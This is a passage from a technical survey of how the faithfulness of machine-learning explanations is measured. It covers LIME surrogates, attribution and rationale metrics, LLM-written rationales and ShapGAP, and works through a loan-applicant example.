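TMS = 1 − *D*_μ(*g*, *f*) / *D*_μ(*r*, *f*)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the original model, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse. For Carla, a natural reference is a predictor that always returns 0.60, the average of the network's seven outputs. With this reference, the gentle formula's skill is 0.59 on the closest three records and 0.84 on all seven, while the steep formula's skill is 1 on the closest three and −0.52 on all seven. R² is the special case where the reference is the average of the original model's outputs on the inputs being scored.

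Practitioners often score a local surrogate on the same kind of inputs they used to fit it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, measures fidelity by R² on LIME's perturbed samples, averaged over the test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested this check. A high R² means that the surrogate fits LIME's neighbourhood well, but it may not fit the region the user cares about.

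### Agreement close to the input

Burger's first experiment measured how much agreement varies with distance. The original model was a small neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents made up of 2,000 points. Burger chose 50 locations where the network gave the two crescents nearly equal probability (between 0.49 and 0.51). Around each location, Burger drew 3,000 random points to fit a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and another 4,500 to score it.

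| Distance from the target | Share of points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall loss is the average of the regional losses, weighted by the share of points in each region:

0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 ≈ 0.0535

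This matches the reported 0.0536 apart from rounding. The region closest to the target contributes only 0.0047 of the total, so a surrogate with no error there would still have an overall loss of about 0.049. At the target, the surrogate's probability was off by 19 percentage points on average. The reference predictor for the skill scores was the network's average probability over the fitting points.

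Burger also checked whether the fitting method caused this result. The surrogates in the table were fitted to the network's yes-or-no decisions, but surrogates fitted to its probabilities had almost the same loss near the target, 0.1093.

The experiment was a hard test because all 50 targets lay on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fastest, and the random points had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, on a pattern only about three units wide. Most of the points used for fitting therefore came from other parts of the pattern. The size of the gap would be different elsewhere, but the weighted average works the same way in any neighbourhood, and the problem gets worse with more features. With five features instead of two, the same procedure would put only about one point in 8,000 within a distance of 0.3.

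Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but that is true only of perfect agreement.

LIME's weights are meant to keep the fit local by discounting distant copies, but this doesn't help if LIME draws too few nearby ones. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) analysed this problem for images in *GLIME*. Suppose an image has 20 patches and LIME hides each with a probability of one half. A typical copy is missing ten patches, and at the default kernel width of 0.25 its weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Copies missing at most one patch have far larger weights, but only about one copy in 50,000 is that close to the original. With so little total weight, the fit depends on the few nearby copies that happen to be drawn and on a term in LIME's regression that pulls all coefficients towards zero.

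The explanation then changes from run to run. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one image, with 16,384 copies each time and different random seeds. The Jaccard index of the two explanations (the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either) was below 0.4. To avoid this, they draw the copies close to the input, which makes the weights unnecessary.

A surrogate can also have a low average error over a neighbourhood while being wrong about the input it is meant to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, compared LIME with two methods of their own that force the surrogate to return the original model's exact output at that input. They explained ten predictions on each of 16 datasets and gave every method the same samples. LIME often had the lower average error. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, for example, its error was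 0.010, against 0.015 for both of their methods. But LIME failed to reproduce the model's output at the input itself in all 160 cases, and Koriche and colleagues attribute its lower average error to not having to match that output.

They prefer to judge an explanation by its relevance error. If an explanation says that the network approved someone because of a high income and low debts, the relevance error is the share of similar applicants with both properties whom the network refuses. When the explanation is a linear formula, the comparison group is all the inputs for which the formula gives the same value as it does for the input being explained.

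Koriche and colleagues prove that fidelity limits this error. Suppose each yes-or-no feature of a sample differs from the explained input with probability *p*, and the formula uses *k* features. Then at least a share (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* of the samples match the input on all *k* features, and the formula gives them all the same value. The error on this comparison group can't exceed the average error divided by the group's share, so

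relevance error ≤ fidelity error / (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With five features, the relevance error can be up to 4.8 times the fidelity error if *p* is 27% (the setting in the comparison above), but only 1.3 times if *p* is 5%. A fidelity score from a tight neighbourhood is therefore much better evidence about the explained decision than the same score from a loose one. The guarantee holds only if the formula is exact at the explained input, so it doesn't cover LIME's explanations.

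### Applicants who could not exist

Invented inputs can also be impossible. In a second experiment, Burger used five numerical features (age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours) from Adult, a set of US census records. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 altered records with each of three methods and counted how many contained physically impossible values, such as a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week.

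Adding independent random noise to each feature broke a constraint in 72.9% of records. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. This happens because capital gains and losses can't be negative, and for many people both are zero. Symmetric noise then makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in about 75% of copies. The third method, which drew real records from a person's 150 nearest neighbours in the training data, broke no constraints.

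The rate depends heavily on the features. On six other features, including age and working hours but not capital gains, LIME's own generator broke physical constraints in only 0.2% of copies. However, 99.9% of the copies contained a fractional number where the data have whole numbers.

Other generated inputs are possible but very unusual, and preserving correlations does help avoid these. Burger tested this on measurements of breast tumours. A tumour's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, so independent noise often produces a large radius with a small perimeter. A criterion that would flag about 10% of real records as unusual flagged 66.4% of the copies made with independent noise, compared with 11.7% of those made with noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, the figures were 7.5% and 7.3%.

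Burger points out that neither kind of bad input proves a surrogate is inaccurate. An analyst may sometimes want strange inputs. For example, a record with negative debts is a sensible way to test how the bank's network reacts to typing errors. Such records are unsuitable for explaining Carla's approval to her, because a formula fitted to them will partly describe how the network treats people who can't exist.

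### The same fidelity with different reasons

Burger's third experiment varied the fitting inputs and kept the scoring inputs fixed. The original model was a random forest trained on six features of the census data: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's usual weighted linear formula six times, using 1,500 inputs from a different source each time. Burger then scored all six fitted formulas on the same 50 real people, those closest to the person in data kept out of the fitting.

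| Source of fitting inputs | Most important feature changed | Squared disagreement | Error at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours (baseline) | – | 0.00642 | 0.043 |
| Real neighbours, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.00642 | 0.044 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.00641 | 0.034 |
| Categorical features shuffled | 17.6% | 0.00658 | 0.034 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.00656 | 0.034 |
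| LIME's own generator | 90.0% | 0.01718 | 0.089 |

Shuffling a feature keeps its values but reassigns them among the neighbours, which breaks its links with the other features. When Burger shuffled every feature, the most important feature in the formula changed in 20.4% of cases, while the squared disagreement hardly changed. Part of that 20.4% is sampling noise, since a fresh draw from the same neighbours changed the top feature 8.0% of the time.

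A linear formula can do this because features overlap. "Married" and "husband" carry much of the same information, so a formula can put more weight on one and less on the other and still return similar outputs for real people. If one formula attributes Carla's approval to her income and an equally faithful one attributes it to her lack of missed payments, the analyst can't use the fidelity score to choose between them.

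In the last row, LIME's own generator led to a different top feature in 90.0% of cases and to more than twice the disagreement, and 18.1% of the formula's outputs on the real neighbours fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Burger warns against reading too much into these results and does not present the comparison as an evaluation of LIME in general. LIME's generator draws on the whole training population instead of a person's neighbours, so it differs from the other sources in scale and range as well as in how it treats correlations, and the comparison can't separate these causes. The scoring inputs also favour the other five sources, which all start from real neighbours. Still, an analyst who wants to describe how a model treats real people like Carla has some reason to avoid the default settings, because the disagreement was higher with LIME's generator in all ten random splits of the data.

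### Newer methods and the inputs behind their scores

Several recent methods are reported to have much higher local fidelity than LIME. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the decision boundary. It draws 150 points within 0.2 of the input, changes each just enough to flip the original model's decision, then changes the result just enough to flip the decision back. It then fits a logistic formula to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary. Over 18 combinations of dataset and network, the best version had a mean R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. For one network that classifies forest types, the figures were 0.972 and 0.026.

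Khadka and colleagues computed these scores on different inputs, testing their own method, ABLE, on fresh points from its small neighbourhood and each rival on points from that rival's neighbourhood. In one of their datasets, which has 30 features each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, ABLE's points lie at most 0.2 from the input, while LIME's usual generator would put most of its points more than 5 away. It isn't clear which method benefits. A network is closer to linear in a small region, which makes high agreement easier, but its outputs also vary less there, which lowers R² for the same error. ABLE may well be more faithful near the input, but only scoring the methods on the same points could establish that.

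Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) made a better comparison in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. Their method, HF-LIME, replaces LIME's linear formula with one whose slope can change at chosen points, and it samples close to the input. They compared it with LIME and an earlier method, LEMON, scoring all three on 50,000 points drawn from the same distribution around each input. HF-LIME's root-mean-squared error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

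LEMON uses the same nearby sampling as HF-LIME but still fits a straight line. Its error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling alone accounts for a large part of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME, and a user who wants a plain linear formula can get that part by using LEMON. HF-LIME's error was not always lower than LEMON's. On breast cancer data with a neural network, at LIME's default kernel width, HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

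Shrestha and colleagues also varied the kernel width, which in their tests determined both the fitting and the scoring region. On a neural network that classifies wines, increasing the width from 0.1 to 4 raised LIME's error from 0.064 to 0.811 and HF-LIME's from 0.008 to 0.203. The default width for this dataset is about 2.7, which they consider too large to be truly local. Because the error can vary more than tenfold for the same method, dataset and model, readers need to know the kernel width to interpret it.

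Replacing the line with a more flexible model doesn't always improve fidelity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses a decision tree with gradual splits instead of yes-or-no ones. On Californian house prices, the tree's R² was 0.960, compared with 0.297 for LIME's linear formula, but on house prices in Ames, Iowa, it was 0.713, compared with 0.865 for the linear formula. The paper measures R² on perturbed samples, but its definition doesn't specify the radius or whether those samples were kept out of the fitting. Both details matter more for a flexible surrogate because it can memorise the samples it was fitted to.

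### What to report with a local score

For Carla's explanation, the analyst should give enough detail for somebody else to reproduce the score and see what it covers:

- **Distribution.** She should say where the fitting inputs and the scoring inputs came from, and keep the two sets separate. Real applicants similar to Carla are suitable for describing how the network treats people like her. If Carla wants to know what she could change, copies with different debts or income are better, and copies with a different age are of no use.
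- **Radius.** She should report the error at Carla's own record, within a small stated distance and over the whole neighbourhood, with the number of inputs in each. If the small region contains only a handful, she can generate more there.
- **Reference predictor.** She should name the reference and give both losses, because a squared error of 0.01 is worthless if a constant prediction does equally well.
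- **Invalid inputs.** She should list the constraints she checked, such as no negative debts, and the share of generated records that broke them. Records that are merely unusual need a separate count.
- **Repeat runs.** She should repeat the explanation with different random seeds and report how much the score varies and how often the leading feature changes. The energy study repeated each explanation ten times.

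Burger advises against merging these figures into one score, because their relative importance depends on the use. If the leading feature changes in one run out of five, that might not trouble an engineer who needs only the formula's predictions, but it would matter a great deal to Carla, who wants to know the reason. An explanation that only lists each feature's influence needs a different test, such as removing the listed features and recording how the network's output changes.

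## Measuring faithfulness when the explanation makes no predictions

A feature attribution might give Ana +0.35 for having missed no payments. It has no outputs to compare with the network's, so an analyst can't compute a fidelity score for it. The same is true of a rationale, which picks out part of her record, such as her income, as the reason for her approval. It is also true of a reason that a language model writes in a sentence.

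Looking at an explanation reveals little about whether it is faithful. Suppose a heatmap (an attribution for an image, drawn as coloured pixels) highlights the grass instead of the dog. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a viewer can't tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model relies on the grass. A convincing heatmap is not good evidence of faithfulness either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that an edge detector, which uses no information about the model, produces maps that look like those of several explanation methods. They add that giving every pixel the same number produces a useless explanation that still satisfies several of the formal requirements (axioms) researchers have proposed.

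Evaluators therefore turn the explanation into a claim about how the model will respond to a changed input, then change the input and check. But most explanations support more than one such claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, observe that a rationale can mean that the output depends on the chosen features, or that those features are enough to produce it. An attribution can be a prediction of how much the score will change, a ranking of the features, or just a way to select the top few.

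### Attributions as forecasts

Suppose the network's score for approving Ana is 1.00. The analyst replaces one item at a time in Ana's record with the value for a typical refused applicant. Replacing the payment record lowers the score by 0.35, replacing the debts lowers it by 0.20, and replacing the income lowers it by 0.10. If the attribution is a forecast, it should have predicted these drops.

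Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error of the forecast and call it infidelity:

INFD(φ) = E[(φ·*I* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²], with *I* drawn from μ

Here *x* is the input, *I* is the change made to it, μ is the distribution that supplies the changes, and φ is the attribution. To get the predicted drop, φ·*I*, the analyst multiplies each feature's attribution by the amount that feature changed and adds up the results. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

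Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask only that the two quantities rise and fall together. Their measure, usually called faithfulness correlation, is

corr(Σ φᵢ over *i* in *S*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* at baseline))

where *S* runs over sets of features of a fixed size, and the baseline is a reference value for each feature. A score of 1 means that the attributions in each set add up to a total exactly in step with the drop that follows when the analyst resets the set.

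The two measures can disagree about Ana. The table compares two attributions. Features are replaced one at a time, and each replacement counts as one unit of change.

| | Actual drop | Doubled attribution | Flattened attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Debts | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Infidelity** (lower is better) | | 0.0575 | 0.0075 |
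| **Faithfulness correlation** (higher is better) | | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The doubled attribution gets the proportions right, but every amount is wrong. The flattened one is closer on the amounts but makes the payment record and the debts look equally important. The doubled attribution is better for finding out what mattered most to the network, while the flattened one is better for predicting Ana's score after a change.

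Infidelity also depends heavily on μ. Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution has the lowest possible infidelity for several kinds of change, and found that different choices favour different well-known methods:

- If the changes are tiny nudges to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, the slope of the model's output in each feature.
- If each change sets one feature to zero, the best is occlusion, which reports the resulting drop in score. (The attribution has to be multiplied by the feature values first.)
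- If the changes set whole groups of features to zero, with a particular weighting of the groups, the best is the Shapley value, again after that multiplication. This is a feature's average contribution to the score over every order in which the features could be added.

The evaluator's choice of changes therefore largely determines which explanation scores best. Some choices barely test anything. If μ contains a single change, such as replacing Ana's whole record at once, any attribution with the right total has zero infidelity, even one that assigns the entire drop to her years in the job.

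Faithfulness correlation also depends on the baseline. Bhatt and colleagues list several proposed baselines, including the average of the training data and an input for which the model's output is close to zero. They also warn that their estimates may be inaccurate because they sample the sets of features rather than testing every one; even 20 features have 184,756 sets of ten.

An attribution is stable if it changes little between similar inputs. Stability alone is worthless, since an attribution that never changes is perfectly stable, but it need not conflict with fidelity. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs usually made it more stable and lowered its infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, concludes that the real tension is between fidelity at the input itself and fidelity averaged over the neighbourhood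 that μ defines. The steep and gentle formulas for Carla involved the same tension.

### Enough, or needed?

For rationales, the standard measures come from a benchmark of text-classification tasks that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*. If *s* is the model's score for the class it originally predicted and *R* is the rationale, then

sufficiency = *s*(full input) − *s*(only *R*)

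comprehensiveness = *s*(full input) − *s*(input without *R*)

Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better.

Suppose one method explains Ana's approval by her income (rationale *a*) and another by her payment record (rationale *b*).

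| | *a*: income | *b*: payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the full record | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score with only the rationale | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Score without the rationale | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| **Sufficiency** (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| **Comprehensiveness** (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Her income ranks higher on sufficiency and her payment record ranks higher on comprehensiveness, and both rankings are correct. Income alone gets her more than halfway, but the rest of her record almost makes up for its absence. A clean payment record alone earns her very little, yet the network marks her down sharply without it. More data would not remove the conflict, because income is closer to being enough and the payment record is closer to being needed.

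Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are closely related. Keeping only the income is the same as deleting everything else, so the sufficiency of a rationale equals the comprehensiveness of the rest of the input. A rationale does well on sufficiency when deleting all the other features at once barely changes the model's output.

DeYoung and colleagues compared scoring the words of a text by gradient, by LIME, and by attention (the weights the network uses to combine the words). They built rationales from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. On five of seven datasets, the gradient scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

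These reversals were small, though, with gaps in sufficiency between 0.009 and 0.015. On one of the five datasets, a fact-checking one, attention did no better than a random ordering of the words. LIME beat the other two methods on both measures in six of the seven datasets, often by a wide margin, so the choice of measure mattered most when the explanations were about equally good.

Faithfulness to the model is separate from agreement with people. DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well each method's scores picked out the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. On film reviews, LIME was the best of the three methods on both faithfulness measures, but its agreement with the annotators was 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. Attention reached 0.417, so a reader who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen attention.

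Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can conflict with both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. An attribution with those values has zero infidelity when the changes affect one feature at a time, and it ranks the first and second features highest. But removing the third and fourth together lowers the score by 19 points, because each compensates for the loss of the other. An attribution that ranks those two highest therefore does better on comprehensiveness, while one that ranks the second and third highest does better on sufficiency. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

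### Eight measures in three families

To show where such measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by three choices. The evaluator decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. In symbols,

Faith(*e*) = *A*[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where *e* is the explanation, ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses each one, and *A* combines them. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form, reversing the sign where necessary so that higher is always better.

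| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correspondence** | | | |
| Infidelity | copies changed according to μ | minus the squared error of the predicted drop | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | copies with a fixed number of features at baseline | the actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |
| **Dependence** | | | |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | drop in score | one comparison |
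| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | copies with more and more of the top-ranked features altered | drop in score | mean |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | copies with noise in the top-ranked features | size of the change, up or down | mean |
| **Retained support and invariance** | | | |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | minus the drop in score | one comparison |
| Insertion AUC | a blurred image with more and more of the top-ranked pixels restored | score | mean |
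| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | copies with noise in all but the top-ranked features | minus the size of the change | mean |

Measures in the correspondence family compare the attribution's numbers with observed changes in the score. Those in the dependence family test whether disturbing the named features changes the score. Those in the last family test whether the named features alone can maintain the score, or whether the score stays the same when the other features are disturbed.

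The table also shows that comprehensiveness and AOPC assess each comparison in the same way and differ only in the inputs they compare. Comprehensiveness and PGI can rate the same explanation in opposite ways because PGI ignores the sign of the change in score. It therefore tests whether a feature mattered to the score, but not whether it supported the approval. Suppose a method names Ana's short time in her job as the reason for her approval, when in fact it counted against her, and altering it raises her score by 0.2. Comprehensiveness gives the rationale −0.2, which is worse than it would give for naming an irrelevant feature, but PGI counts the change of 0.2 in the rationale's favour.

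Shanklin and colleagues cover only attributions and rationales, and tests that don't change the model. They acknowledge that an evaluator can sometimes move part of a calculation from the assessment to the combination without changing the ranking. Their scheme does not determine which measure to use. They base that choice on what the explanation is for, and work through the example of the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

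### Tests of the measures themselves

An evaluator could try to settle these conflicts by finding out which measures work. Nobody has a correct explanation of a complex model to compare a measure's scores with, so Tomsett and colleagues tested the measures for reliability, which psychologists require of their questionnaires. A measure must be reliable to be right, but reliability isn't enough, since a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is also reliable.

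They trained one network to sort small colour images into ten classes and explained its outputs with four methods, with the edge detector as a baseline. They then asked three questions about AOPC and an early form of faithfulness correlation that alters one pixel at a time:

- Does a measure rank the explanation methods in the same order from image to image? They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it is random.
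- Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together across the images?
- Do different measures agree about the same method's maps?

The measures could be unreliable for individual images, and they did not all measure the same kind of fidelity. The results also depended on details that authors often leave unexplained, such as whether to replace a pixel with the average colour or a random one. The ranking of methods can change from image to image without the measure being at fault, since one method may really be better for some images and worse for others. But a user who sees a single heatmap can't rely on a ranking averaged over thousands of images.

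Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a more direct test. They defined a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

*D*(*F*) = P(*F* ranks *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Testing a measure of faithfulness requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known. Chan and colleagues made such pairs by matching the output of an explanation method with random explanations. A measure that fails this test is useless, but passing shows only that it can distinguish an explanation from noise. It doesn't show that the measure can help the evaluator at the bank, who has to choose between two sensible explanations.

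In the same line of work, Barr and colleagues documented disagreement among faithfulness metrics in 2023, and MetaQuantus, introduced that year, offers another way to identify reliable ones. Later criticism has been blunter. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who in the same year questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for models that work on graphs and recommended setting a metric's parameters to suit the task.

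Shanklin and colleagues' own contribution is to separate reliability from the choice of claim. Even if sufficiency and comprehensiveness each gave the same score every time they were run on the same rationale, they would still score different rationales highest for Ana.

### Unnatural inputs

All eight measures require altered inputs, which can be as unrealistic as LIME's invented applicants. For example, a sufficiency test may reduce a film review to three disconnected words. If the score then falls sharply, the model may have lost information it needs, or it may behave erratically on fragments. The analyst can't tell which from the drop alone. Shanklin and colleagues cite several similar critiques, including one by Hase, Xie and Bansal from 2021.

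In tabular data, it isn't clear how to remove a feature. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* that the model still receives another value in its place. Setting Ana's income to zero creates an implausible record, with no income but debt still listed as 20% of income. Using the average income keeps the record plausible, but the change may be too small to show how much income matters.

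Images also have the opposite problem. Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels removes very little information, because the surrounding pixels reveal what was deleted, so they delete whole squares. This does remove information, but it also leaves holes that no photograph would have.

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a procedure Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, answers the objection by training a new model on the altered inputs. The evaluator computes a heatmap for every training image, deletes the most important pixels from each, and trains a network of the same design from scratch on the resulting images. The new network has therefore been trained on images with missing pixels. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the heatmaps had identified pixels that mattered.

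But retraining means the evaluator is testing a different model. Suppose the bank's network relies on income, so an attribution that identifies income is correct, and job titles carry nearly the same information. When the evaluator deletes income and retrains, the new network learns to use job titles, its accuracy hardly falls, and the correct attribution gets a low ROAR score. The procedure measures whether the information in the deleted features is available elsewhere in the data, which may have little to do with what the original network used.

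Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their tests for two other reasons. ROAR rates an explanation method as a whole, so Ana can't use it to check whether her own explanation is faithful, and the repeated retraining takes a lot of computation.

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to explain a model whose important features are already known, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME. Velmurugan and colleagues used decision trees, where the correct explanation is the set of features the tree tested to reach its answer. They measured recall, the share of those features that the explanation includes, and precision, the share of the features in the explanation that are correct.

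One of their trees predicts diabetes, and for one patient it tests only glucose level and number of pregnancies. An explanation that named glucose, pregnancies and age would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. In their evaluations of LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, neither was clearly better, because the results depended on the data and the model. They acknowledge that the main weakness of this approach is that a method can explain a small tree well and a large neural network badly.

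### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write a fluent reason for any answer, even if it reached the answer another way. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two recent faithfulness measures to such explanations from GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama, and Mistral-7B. All four models are far behind the best models of 2026.

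One measure comes from a framework called LExT. It is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- **Questions.** The model writes at least five questions based on the explanation, then judges whether the explanation answers each one. The score is the share it judges answerable.
- **Rewriting.** The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. It scores 1 if it changes its own answer after reading the new version, and 0 otherwise.
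- **Missing words.** The model names the five words that mattered most, and the evaluators black them out. If it still gives an answer with all five missing, it scores 0. Otherwise they remove the words one at a time, and the score is the share of removals after which the model reports that it lacks information.

The other measure is a flip test, which Dhaini and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Madsen and colleagues. The model edits its explanation as little as possible so that it supports a particular different answer. In a fresh session, the model then answers the question again, given the edited explanation. If it switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

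On 310 questions from ECQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the two measures disagreed on whether the explanation was faithful in 48.3% of cases. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for the larger Llama. Across all six datasets, the rate was 50.4%. Two measures that each labelled a random half of the explanations faithful would disagree about as often.

The rewriting part of LExT is nearly the same as the flip test, but it makes up only a third of the LExT score, and the other parts test different things. The questions part is especially lenient because its questions come from the explanation, so almost any coherent text should be enough to answer them, whatever made the model choose its answer.

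The 48% disagreement rate also depends on the cut-off used to turn LExT scores into yes-or-no verdicts. LExT produces a number between 0 and 1 with no natural cut-off, so Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset. This was meant to select roughly the top quarter, but it often selected far more. For Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, 158 of 250 explanations met the LExT cut-off but failed the flip test, so at least 63% met the cut-off. Presumably many explanations had tied scores at that point.

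In sarcasm detection, the direction of disagreement depended on the model, although Dhaini and colleagues write that it was consistent across models within each dataset. LExT was more lenient in 83 of 88 disagreements for Mistral-7B, but in only 16 of 99 for the smaller Llama. Their description does hold for school mathematics, where LExT was more lenient in 119 of 129 disagreements on average. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that one measure is consistently stricter.

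The choice of measure mattered when Dhaini and colleagues used LExT and the flip test to select six worked examples for a prompt. Picking the examples with the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one percentage point under either measure, averaged over every model and dataset. But on school mathematics, Mistral-7B answered 48.7% of problems correctly with randomly chosen examples, 43.0% with examples chosen using LExT and 8.2% with examples chosen using the flip test.

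A customer would also want to know how the model reached its decision, but neither measure directly reveals this, as Dhaini and colleagues accept. Suppose a language model refuses Ben a loan and writes that he missed a payment. The analyst has the model change the explanation to say that he made every payment, and it now approves him. The explanation passes the flip test, but the result shows only that the model follows the text it is given. It might have refused Ben because of his postcode. To check this, the analyst would have to change the postcode in Ben's record, without showing the model any explanation, and see whether the decision changed.

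## Checking what a high fidelity score leaves out

A surrogate can agree with the original model on every applicant in the test data and still give the wrong reason for every decision. We can test a surrogate with the same kind of edit that would test a language model's stated reason, such as changing only the postcode in Ben's record.

### The same decisions for different reasons

Suppose the bank serves a town with two postcodes, north and south. In its records, everyone in the north earns more than $40,000 and everyone in the south earns less. The network uses only income and approves anyone above $40,000. The analyst's surrogate uses only the postcode and approves anyone from the north.

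| Applicant | Network (income) | Surrogate (postcode) |
|---|---|---|
| North, $55,000 | approve | approve |
| South, $30,000 | refuse | refuse |
| North, income changed to $30,000 | refuse | approve |
| South, income changed to $55,000 | approve | refuse |

Fidelity is 100% on the real applicants and 0% on the edited ones. Testing more held-out applicants from the same town would not expose the difference. Anyone who read the surrogate would conclude that the bank refuses people because of where they live, and a southern applicant who moved north for that reason would be refused again.

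Two features rarely coincide exactly in real data, but they are often correlated. The news organisation ProPublica used a linear model to explain COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) objects that a variable such as race can be important in the linear model without being important in COMPAS. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a surrogate that doesn't use race could imitate a model that does.

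Editing the income exposes the problem here because the analyst knows which feature to edit, but with fifty features she might not know. DFKI's catalogue therefore includes checks of internal fidelity, which is how similarly the two models justify their predictions. She could compute a feature attribution for each model on the same applicant and count the top features they share. Or she could compare counterfactuals, the altered records that would reverse each model's decision. For a southerner earning $30,000, the network's counterfactual has a higher income, while the surrogate's has a northern postcode.

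A measure called ShapGAP compares the whole attributions instead of just the top features. It uses SHAP, whose values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. If *S*ₘ(*x*) is the list of SHAP values for the original model on input *x*, and *S*ₛ(*x*) is the list for the surrogate, then

ShapGAP = (1/*n*) Σ *d*(*S*ₘ(*x*ᵢ), *S*ₛ(*x*ᵢ))

where *n* is the number of inputs and *d* is a distance. Lower is better.

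Suppose half the town's applicants are northerners, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP distributes +0.5 among the features for each approved applicant. It attributes all of this to income for the network and to postcode for the surrogate. The Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. The cosine distance, which compares only the proportions, is 1, because no feature has a nonzero value in both lists. Refused applicants give the same distances, so ShapGAP is 0.71 with Euclidean distance or 1 with cosine distance, even though fidelity is 100%.

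If the surrogate's SHAP values were all half the size of the network's, the cosine version would be 0 and the Euclidean version would not. The Euclidean version is better for checking the sizes of the values, but a few inputs with very large differences can dominate its average.

ShapGAP's developers tested it on breast tumour records and German credit applications. They used logistic regression and decision trees of three to five levels to imitate a complex model. On both datasets, logistic regression had higher fidelity than the trees but a much larger ShapGAP, so the developers concluded that the trees were the more faithful explanations.

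That conclusion needs some care because the original model for the credit data was a random forest, which is made of trees, so a tree's attributions may resemble the forest's for that reason alone. Anyone using the Euclidean version also has to convert the SHAP values to the same scale first, since those computed from a logistic formula's coefficients are naturally in log-odds, while those for a forest are usually in probabilities.

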